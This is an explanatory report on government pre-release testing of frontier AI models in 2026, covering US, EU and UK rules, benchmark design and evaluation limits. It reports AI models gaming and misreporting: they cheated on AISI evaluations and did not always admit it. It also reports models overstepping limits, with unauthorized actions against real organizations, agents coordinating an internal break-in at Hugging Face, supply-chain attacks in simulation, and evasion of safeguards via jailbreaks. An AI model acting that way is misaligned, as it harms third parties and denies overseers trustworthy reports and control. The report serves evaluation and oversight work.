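In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a process with four steps:

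1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as covered frontier models.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
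4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The developer can decline at every step. A clause in the order also bars reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. If those partners use the model for several weeks before the public does, government testers may get some extra time. But 30 days is the maximum, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and a developer could offer only three.

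The order covers less than its title suggests. The benchmarks measure hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. "Access" could mean anything from the ordinary interface to the weights. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish them, and developers don't have to act on them.

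The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that they might not know in advance whether a model qualified, because the criteria are secret. It also expects foreign companies to hesitate before giving their models to an American intelligence agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and proposes using outside assessors.

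### How voluntary is the American scheme?

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public and said the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The center argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only.

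*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. On paper, the law seems to support the official. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not have created a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But the Commerce Department took a product off the market without a licensing system, by using existing export law.

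Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the June decision as arbitrary. The government acted after the model's release, apparently because Amazon had reported a way past its safeguards, and without a formal test or agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but mainly objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president.

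The threat of export controls probably makes companies more willing to hand over their models. It could also make them less candid, since anything a tester finds might become grounds for blocking the product. Clear rules about how officials may use test results would reduce that worry, but the administration has not published any.

### The framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the order's voluntary framework at the start of August and briefed companies on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, along with some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The public has had to rely on leaks. People briefed on the meetings gave these details to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

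- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either.
- It excludes open-weight models.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.
- The government wants versions as close as possible to the one the company will release.

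One reason to prefer nearly finished models is that results from an early version may understate the product's capabilities, as AISI learned with Claude Mythos Preview. But a company that learns of a problem in a nearly finished model has little time to fix it.

Leaving out open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for them. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after release, but it cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded. However, the exclusion spares smaller American developers a burden, and a voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over the Chinese companies that make the strongest open models.

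The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The day before, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked Trump to release it, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). ARI had complained in August that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Another group, Protect Democracy, sued and obtained 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers.

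There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since a developer that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the framework is a procedure, and the order does not classify it. In Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that officials also did not say how they would report results or which metrics they would use. A hospital would therefore have nowhere to check whether a new model had passed.

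### The European Union's legal powers

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a data-training company.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a provider's technical documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is following the rules. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The office can appoint independent experts and require access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. It has to explain why it wants access and set a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million,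 whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

These powers are much stronger than those of American or British testers, but they mostly apply after release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Providers of the most powerful models must notify the Commission early, in some cases before training ends, but they do not have to let officials test every model before launch. The Act is therefore better suited to investigating a product already on sale than to checking one quickly in the month before launch.

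The procedure could also be slow. An official might request documents, find them inadequate, demand access and then have to answer the company's lawyers, which could easily take longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's last two major releases. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to show how a contested case would go. Most compliance may come from companies answering informal requests to avoid a fine, as often happens in other areas of EU regulation.

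### The White House holds models back from Britain

In September 2026, AISI learned that its voluntary agreements guaranteed little. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organizations and did not give it to AISI. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them.

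The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the official gave the reason "they're American companies" and claimed that the White House already had the same policy for all new frontier models. A British official confirmed the report.

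The request fits one reading of the executive order. If a foreign government counts as a "trusted partner", the American review comes first and AISI has to wait up to 30 days. Axios's sources could not say in August whether any foreign government would qualify, so British officials may have been subject to a rule they could not read.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied privately to restore access, Butcher reports. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. By November AISI had an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and was again testing models before release.

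The gap is usually given as 17 days, counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1 it must have been longer, because Anthropic withheld that model before Politico published its story. Once Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models were on sale, AISI could presumably use them like any other customer, but by then it was too late to influence their release.

The delay could also have hurt the American government. AISI has far more money than its American counterpart and had worked with it before, so shutting AISI out meant fewer experts looking for problems in the weeks when a company could still fix them. Securing American networks first is a legitimate aim, but the White House could have asked AISI to share its findings with American agencies instead of asking it to wait.

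Britain has not responded by seeking a legal right to test models. Narayan planned changes to a cybersecurity bill that, as Butcher describes them, would make operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches but would not make developers hand over models. A legal right to test might not have helped much anyway, because a British court would struggle to enforce it against an American company that was following a White House request.

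### What testers can do in 30 days

A team can run many tests in 30 days if the tests already exist. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of AISI's Zero Energy network took about five hours and $50 of compute. At that length and cost, a team running ten attempts at a time, day and night, could finish about 1,440 in 30 days for about $72,000.

Running a test 1,440 times can put a fairly tight limit on how often something happens. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*. If all 1,440 attempts failed, a tester could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 0.2%.

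But this holds only for the prompts and tools that the tester used. AISI could not have learned from more runs of the same setup whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved Zero Energy with different prompting. Elicitation needs people to study a model's mistakes and try something else, and that work is hard to speed up with more computers.

The table compares the times for some common tasks with the 30-day limit. The times for Zero Energy and METR come from actual cases, and the others are rough estimates.

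| Task | Time | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Run existing automated tests | hours to days | Yes |
| Adapt prompts and tools to the new model | 1 to 4 weeks | Partly |
| Search for general ways past the safeguards | days to weeks | Yes, but finding none proves little |
| Retest after the developer fixes a problem | several days | Only if testers find the problem early |
| Build a new test like Zero Energy | 5 months | No |
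| Measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work | several months | No |
| Publish findings after the company reviews them (METR, Mythos 5.2) | 47 days | No |

A sensible team would therefore run its automated tests in the first few days and tell the developer about serious problems immediately. If it reported a weakness on day 25, the company would have five days to change the safeguards and the testers would have no time to check the change. The government's review of GPT-5.6 was even shorter, with 12 days between the limited release and clearance for a broad one.

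Reviews also overlap. If three companies together release a model every 25 days on average and each review takes 30 days, the government would have an average of 1.2 models under review at a time (30/25). That average is manageable, but a team might have nothing to test one week and three models the next.

### Longer reviews or a slower frontier

A longer review would give testers more time for elicitation and for checking repairs, though even the 90 days in the earlier draft would not be enough to build a test like Zero Energy. A 90-day review would also raise the average number of models under review to 3.6, and a company on OpenAI's schedule would have its next model ready before the government had finished reviewing the last one.

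Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". Slowing the growth of models' abilities would help at every stage of testing. A longer review only delays each release, while the company can keep training new models, so abilities inside the company grow as fast as before. If the doubling time for hacking ability were twice as long, for example, models would become 1.4 times as able during the five months it takes to build a test like Zero Energy, instead of 2.1 times.

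Getting everyone to slow down is difficult because a company that slows alone loses customers, and a country that does so may lose its lead. A government would also need to check that companies were complying, which would require much deeper access than any current tester has. Reviews are far easier to arrange because the government can deal with each company separately.

Opponents of both ideas emphasize the harm that delay could do. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical-risk firm Stratfor, warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. AISI estimates that closed models lead open ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking. By that rough measure, a 30-day delay would use up 14% to 25% of the lead in the market, and a 90-day delay would use up 43% to 75%. The companies' lead in research would shrink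 less, since they could keep working during the delay.

Delay also hurts defenders, who could use a new model to find and repair holes in their own networks. The order addresses this by giving trusted partners early access, but a small company that is not on the list has to wait. A 30-day wait seems a modest drawback, especially when the model could do serious damage. A 90-day wait is much harder to justify unless the testers have a specific problem to investigate. A short standard review that officials could extend for a stated reason would avoid most of the delay, though it would need a clear legal basis and some limit on repeated extensions.

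Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves. In September he presided over the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a self-regulation pact among AI companies. Butcher contrasts this with the position of Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, who has pledged to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards. Self-regulation avoids waiting for a government, and developers know their own models best.

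The summer's accidents support both sides of this argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests, even though these failures were embarrassing. But their precautions had not prevented the break-ins, and outsiders could not check whether the companies had disclosed everything. The administration appears to have changed its position slightly since then. The Straits Times reports that on October 9 Trump's AI task force told developers they must report security incidents involving their models.

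### Models at work before release

A review timed to a release can miss a model that its developer is already using. Companies test unreleased models for weeks or months, and staff may use them to write software or do research. A model with access to a company's internal systems can cause harm there even if the model is never released.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is the clearest case so far. OpenAI confirmed the break-in in July, and two of its researchers traced it back to early May at a security conference in August. Agents working with an unreleased model had struggled with security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. According to Nolan's summary, the notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. A government review that began 30 days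 before release could easily have missed the early weeks, when someone might have noticed the notes and stopped the agents.

The American order leaves some room for earlier testing because developers can ask about models "under development". But the leaked framework encourages them to submit nearly finished versions. Nolan interprets the framework's limits on employee access as applying to the company's own staff during the review. If that is right, the limits would reduce internal use for up to 30 days, but a company could still use the model freely for months before submitting it. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it exempts development work before a model reaches the market.

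Longer reviews would give the government more time with each model but could leave it further behind what companies are running internally. If a company has to wait 90 days to sell a model, it may be the model's only user for those 90 extra days, unless the rules also limit internal use.

One remedy would be to start the review when employees first get broad use of a model, or when the company connects it to important internal systems. Another would be to give testers regular access, perhaps every month, to a company's most capable model, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Either would let testers see models earlier and spread their work more evenly. Companies would object that many internal versions never become products and that outsiders would learn their research plans. A voluntary scheme would also depend entirely on companies' honesty, because they would have to tell the government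 about models that nobody outside the company knew existed.

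## Building tests that stay useful as models improve

Once testers have access to a model, they need tests that it cannot already pass. A good test takes months to build, and a single new model release can make it too easy. Testing bodies have tried several ways to build tests faster or make them last longer, but most save time at one stage and add some at another.

### One evaluation from start to finish

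AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, shows most stages of a government evaluation. AISI began with the threat that hackers would use open models that no company can monitor or withdraw. It wanted to know how long defenders have after a closed model is released before an open model with the same hacking ability comes out.

The next stage is to turn the threat into tasks. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help criminals shut down a real hospital, so evaluators use what *Declare and Justify* (2024) calls proxy tasks, which demand similar skills. AISI's narrow suite has 96 of them, covering areas such as cryptography, breaking into websites and finding flaws in software. In each, the model must find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers.

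Writing the tasks is usually the slowest stage. AISI spent "thousands of hours" on its first test suites, which also covered chemistry, biology and other subjects. The kind of task it uses has also gone out of date before. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute used to adapt public hacking puzzles but moved to custom networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and seldom included the monitoring a real defender would have.

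Evaluators then need human baselines to make scores meaningful. A minister can act on a finding that a model works at the level of someone with five years' experience, but can do little with a finding that it solved 60% of the tasks. AISI sorted its narrow tasks by the experience a person would need. It also estimated that an expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated network of about 20 machines. Baselines are slow to collect because experts are scarce and expensive. They go out of date more slowly than model scores, although an expert who now works with an AI assistant may be much faster than the one AISI timed or consulted.

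Elicitation comes next, and testers have to repeat much of it for every new model. AISI did no special elicitation for the open models in this study, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a 2024 paper, treats any such score as a lower bound on ability.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It left out the other 26 tasks so it could compare the results with those of older models. The table shows rough 95% margins of error for a model that succeeds half the time. The smaller margin applies if all five attempts at a task are independent, and the larger one applies if they always have the same result.

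| Experience a person would need | Tasks | Attempts | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 | 90 | 10 to 23 |
| 1 to 3 years in security | 25 | 125 | 9 to 20 |
| 3 to 10 years | 19 | 95 | 10 to 22 |
| More than 10 years | 8 | 40 | 15 to 35 |
| All tasks | 70 | 350 | 5 to 12 |

The true margin is somewhere between the two, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. Comparisons between models are more precise than this when every model gets the same tasks. Still, eight expert tasks are very few, and these matter most for the strongest models. Adding tasks would help much more than adding attempts, but creating tasks is the slowest stage.

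Software can grade the flags in seconds. Staff also read the records of the attempts to check that a model solved the task as intended, which takes much longer.

Finally, AISI compared each open model with the closed models that scored about the same and counted the months between their releases. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a gap of five months, but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few networks. A model that stalls there may be bad at hacking or may lose track of a long plan.

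The gap of 4 to 7 months comes from these results. AISI reran the comparison with all 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed ones, so the token limit doesn't seem to explain the result. But a gap in months is a poor measure of the gap in ability. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made one of the largest jumps AISI had measured. No open model in the study had matched that jump, and AISI said it could not predict whether later ones would.

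Part of the result was soon out of date. GLM-5.2 had been the strongest open model AISI had tested, but later in July AISI and CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was better at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The tasks and method were still usable, so AISI could update the comparison without starting again.

### How a test saturates

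A test can go out of date even if nobody has seen the questions. A simple model of test scores shows why. Suppose a model's chance *p* of solving a task depends on the gap between its ability *a* and the task's difficulty *d*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

A small gain in ability then raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. An improvement that adds 5 points to a score of 50% adds about 1 point to a score of 95% and 0.2 points to a score of 99%. Gains that small are hard to distinguish from noise. The same problem occurs near zero, where a test is too hard to show that models are improving.

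ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, saturated within about two months in 2026. It measures how far a model gets toward exploiting each of 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. When AISI and CAISI used it to assess Kimi K3 in July, the leading American models averaged about 76%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI unveiled in early September, scored 100%.

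OpenAI also tested Astra on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, where it scored 39%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy noze. Evaluators can use the rebuilt test to tell strong models apart again, but the 61-point drop is hard to interpret. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, or Astra's training data may have included public write-ups of the old ones. To find out which, evaluators have to compare results on old and new flaws of similar difficulty.

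A saturated test can still give some information if the evaluator records more than success or failure. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. The newer model also cost well under half as much to run. Its speed matters to defenders because they have less time to notice an attack before it succeeds. These results do not show whether either model could break into a harder network.

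### Reusable software

Much of the work in an evaluation is the same every time: connecting the model to its tools, isolating it from other systems, recording what it does and calculating a score. AISI wrote software called Inspect to handle these steps and released it for free in April 2024. An Inspect evaluation has a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them and a "scorer" that grades the result. A tester can switch to a new model without rewriting the tasks.

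AISI has steadily added to Inspect. It published dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and later released a tool for searching the records of past runs. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* covers sandboxes, isolated environments where a model can run code without reaching other systems. In 2026 AISI released optstop, which stops repeating a task once the result is precise enough and uses the remaining attempts on tasks whose results are still uncertain.

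Inspect probably saves weeks of programming on each new test, though it doesn't speed up the slowest part of the work, which is thinking of good tasks. It also makes results easier to compare when two institutes use it. This matters to the ten members of the international network of testing institutes, which finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. But someone has to maintain the software, and a mistake in shared code can affect every institute that uses it. Ready-made public tasks are also likely to end up in models' training data.

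### Automatic writing and grading

Newly discovered software flaws are a convenient source of fresh tasks. They appear every month, and a model cannot have learned about a flaw discovered after its training ended. A program could automatically turn many of them into tasks, but people would still need to check that each task has a solution. Language models can also write tasks, but they may tend to write the kind that models already do well, which would make the test too easy without anyone noticing.

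Automatic grading is simple when there is a flag to find. It is harder when the answer is an essay or a laboratory plan, and evaluators increasingly use a second language model as the grader. This saves many hours of expert time but adds a new source of error. If the grader wrongly passes a share *f* of bad answers and wrongly fails a share *g* of good ones, a model with a true success rate *p* gets this score:

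reported score = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

If a model gives a dangerously useful answer 2% of the time and the grader wrongly passes 3% of the useless answers, the reported rate is almost 5%, even if the grader never misses a useful answer. The same grader would raise a true rate of 60% only to about 61%. Automatic grading is therefore weakest for rare, serious dangers, where governments most need a reliable number. In July 2025, AISI published a statistical method for checking such graders, which reduces the expert work but still needs some human grades for comparison.

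### Secret questions

Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include the questions and answers of public tests. They may also tune a model to do well on a famous test. Keeping the questions secret avoids both problems. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

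The main saving from a secret test is that it can last for several generations of models, so NIST does not have to replace it every time a copy leaks. But closed models usually run on their developers' computers, so the tester has to send the secret questions to the company, which could keep a record of them. The tester can get the company to promise not to keep one, run the model on government machines if the company allows it, or use each question only a few times. The last option is the safest but needs the most questions.

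Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers often discover wrong answers and ambiguous questions in public tests, but they cannot check a test they have never seen. Classified tests are even harder for them to correct.

Keeping a test secret only prevents models from memorizing it and developers from tuning models to it. Zero Energy was new to every model that AISI tested on it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still solved it. A model may also be able to tell that a secret test is a test, and might then behave differently. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox on its research platform and found that the agent could identify the institute by name, despite attempts to hide it.

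### Tasks without a planted solution

A traditional hacking puzzle contains a flaw that its author planted, so it can't measure further progress once models reliably find planted flaws. AISI and SpecterOps, an American security company, built Zero Energy without a planted route, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The models had to do their own research, so AISI learned more than it would have from another solved puzzle.

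The private testing company Irregular goes further and uses real software and hardware. In FrontierCyber, one of its tests, models look for flaws that nobody has reported. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite tasks leave plenty of room for models to improve. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The samples may be small, but the labels may also reflect what people find difficult more than what models find difficult. An evaluator could therefore easily misjudge how long the remaining levels will stay useful.

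Open-ended tasks take more work than puzzles at almost every stage. AISI needed five months for Zero Energy and still left out important features of real companies, such as cloud services and ordinary users. A tester who uses real products has to report any flaws to the manufacturer and keep them secret until it can fix them. A model's failure is also hard to interpret, because the tester may not know whether a solution exists. For the most capable models, the extra work still seems worthwhile, since testers can learn little more about them from puzzles.

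### Tests built with companies

Governments can also pay or persuade a company to write the tests. CAISSI has a joint research agreement with Scale AI, which builds testing systems for governments and businesses. Their first test, DualChem, came out on October 28, 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale had experience writing tests, and CAISSI, which knew more about the dangers, chose chemistry as the subject.

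DualChem has 600 expert-written questions on chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically got about half the questions right. The best got about 67%, so the test still has plenty of room to measure improvement. Models often answered questions even when they recognized a possible harmful use. Contrary to what Scale's researchers expected, refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell.

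Working with Scale gave a small government office a large test it might have struggled to write alone, but DualChem appeared 20 months after the partners announced their agreement in February 2025. A company on OpenAI's recent schedule could release eight major models in that time. Some of those months presumably went to choosing a subject and agreeing on how to work together, so a second test should be faster. Scale says it could repeat the process in any field the government wants, though it has a commercial interest in getting that work.

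A partner that sells to AI developers may know the questions a government will use to judge those developers' models. Scale has kept the questions private, which partly addresses this concern, but the government still has to trust Scale's controls. CAISSI also needs enough chemists to tell whether the questions are any good.

### Forecasting from trends

A forecast can give a government more warning than any single score. Instead of asking whether today's model can complete a dangerous task, the evaluator estimates when a model will be able to. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every *D* months, the wait is:

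months = D × log₂(target length / current length)

Suppose the best model can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert 4 hours, and the government is worried about tasks that take 40. That is about 3.3 doublings. Models would reach 40-hour tasks in about 27 months at AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months per doubling, or in about 16 months at its later estimate of 4.7. The choice of estimate changes the deadline by almost a year, which is as long as some agencies take to complete a purchase.

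Forecasting takes little work once the tests exist, and it lets a program start building a test before it is needed. But finding a trend requires comparable results over several years, so AISI kept using the same 70 tasks for its study of open models. Exam boards similarly repeat a few old questions in each new exam. The old tasks eventually become too easy, so evaluators have to introduce harder ones while models still score differently on the old ones. If they wait until every model gets full marks, they can no longer relate scores on the new tasks to scores on the old ones.

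Forecasts also fail when progress jumps, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Governments can use forecasts to decide when to start work on the next test, but should not use them in place of testing the models.

### When models cheat

A model can get the right answer without using the skill being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut, such as searching the internet for a solution or probing the software that runs the test. The models in these evaluations cheated without being told to.

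AISI used another language model to read the full record of each run and flag cheating. Staff improved this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating they had found by hand. It probably missed some cases, so the results are minimum figures. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for the five models, each over 475 runs, and the counts in the table are calculated from those rates.

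| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the differences come largely from how each company trains its models. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable because they did not always admit it. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it.

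Cheating can distort a score in either direction, depending on how the evaluator treats it. In 100 runs, a model might solve the task honestly 40 times, fail honestly 48 times and reach the flag by cheating 12 times. If nobody notices the cheating, the score is 52%. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the score is 40%, which may be too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the 12 runs gives 45% (40 out of 88), which may be too high if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. The evaluator could rerun the 12 tasks with the shortcut closed, but that takes more time.

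AISI says it checks the records of all its published capability tests by hand and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has raised a score, though it cannot rule this out. CAISI has also found cheating in its tests and built a tool to search its old records for more. AISI reports that cheating also seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking for cheating delays results, and pressure to publish before the next model release makes it tempting to check less.

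### Safer tests take more time

A test that harms someone is a bigger problem than an unreliable score. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, traces them to ten of the 122 runs in which seven models were tested on two simulated networks, one old and one new. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions began on July 25. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped the runs within about an hour. Their investigation found no resulting harm, although in several cases an alert person prevented it, rather than a technical barrier.

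AISI had given the models internet access because a real attacker would have it. Mistakes in the instructions for some runs also led the models to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. The test's safety arrangements went out of date as models improved, just as test questions do, and AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough.

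AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. By then it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. Several of its teams worked on the changes with help from the NCSC.

During the interruption, which lasted about two months, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. AISI therefore had fewer ways to examine important new models when the findings would have been most useful. It continued some work, including a study published on September 28 of how GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated environments, where the model could not affect real people.

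The new precautions also make tests less realistic. If testers block most of the internet, a model may fail because it could not download an ordinary tool, and the result will understate what an attacker could do with the model. Testers can approve useful websites in advance or build an imitation of the internet, but both take staff time, and the model may recognize the imitation as fake. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. This seems a reasonable compromise, as long as they report what they blocked alongside the score.

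The Australian Signals Directorate drew similar lessons in *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November. The paper advises testers to limit what a model can reach, to practice shutting a test down, and not to rely only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. This is sensible advice, but a small testing team may spend as much time on containment as on the test itself.

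### Have government tests changed anything?

The best-documented results of government testing are fixes made by the companies tested. CAISI found two problems in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed both within a business day. In September 2025, Anthropic said that a universal jailbreak found by government red-teamers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack. The companies' own testers had evidently missed these problems.

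Government testers have also contradicted a company's description of its product. According to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as good at respecting the boundaries of a task. In simulations for AISI's September study, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI may have measured something different, but a customer who read only the company's announcement would have been misled.

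It is much harder to show that a test changed a release decision. The safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra were tightened after an AISI test, but that might have happened anyway. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the US government's request, but the government made the request before finishing its review. The Commerce Department apparently had no formal test to rely on when it took Anthropic's models off the market that month. No company in these cases has said publicly that it delayed or canceled a model because of a government test result.

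A bad result does not necessarily stop a release either. In 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* recounts that AISI defeated the safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public. Anthropic still released the model, which may have been reasonable, since other companies' models had similar weaknesses and this one was far less capable than those of 2026.

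The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's work strengthens safeguards in real systems, but it gives no example. Companies often want details kept private, and publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. AISI could avoid both problems by publishing yearly totals: how many serious weaknesses it reported, how many the developer already knew about, how many the developer fixed before release, and how long the repairs took. Without such figures, AISI could find it as hard as NIAP did to show that its testing is worth the cost.

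## Computing power and the partnerships that supply it

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy used about $50 of compute, but a full evaluation takes hundreds of runs, and some safety research occupies a supercomputer for weeks. Governments buy some of this compute and get the rest from the companies whose models they test. Using a company's compute saves public money, but it also lets the company see what its testers are looking for, and the company can withdraw access.

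### What testers use compute for

Most testing consists of running a finished model many times. If testers use a company's interface, the company runs the model on its own machines and charges for each token, so the testers need only ordinary servers for their sandboxes and simulated networks.

Testers can also rent many open-weight models by the token, but they usually need their own machines to fine-tune one, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. A criminal could fine-tune a model to remove its refusals or teach it a specialist skill, so testers try the same thing first.

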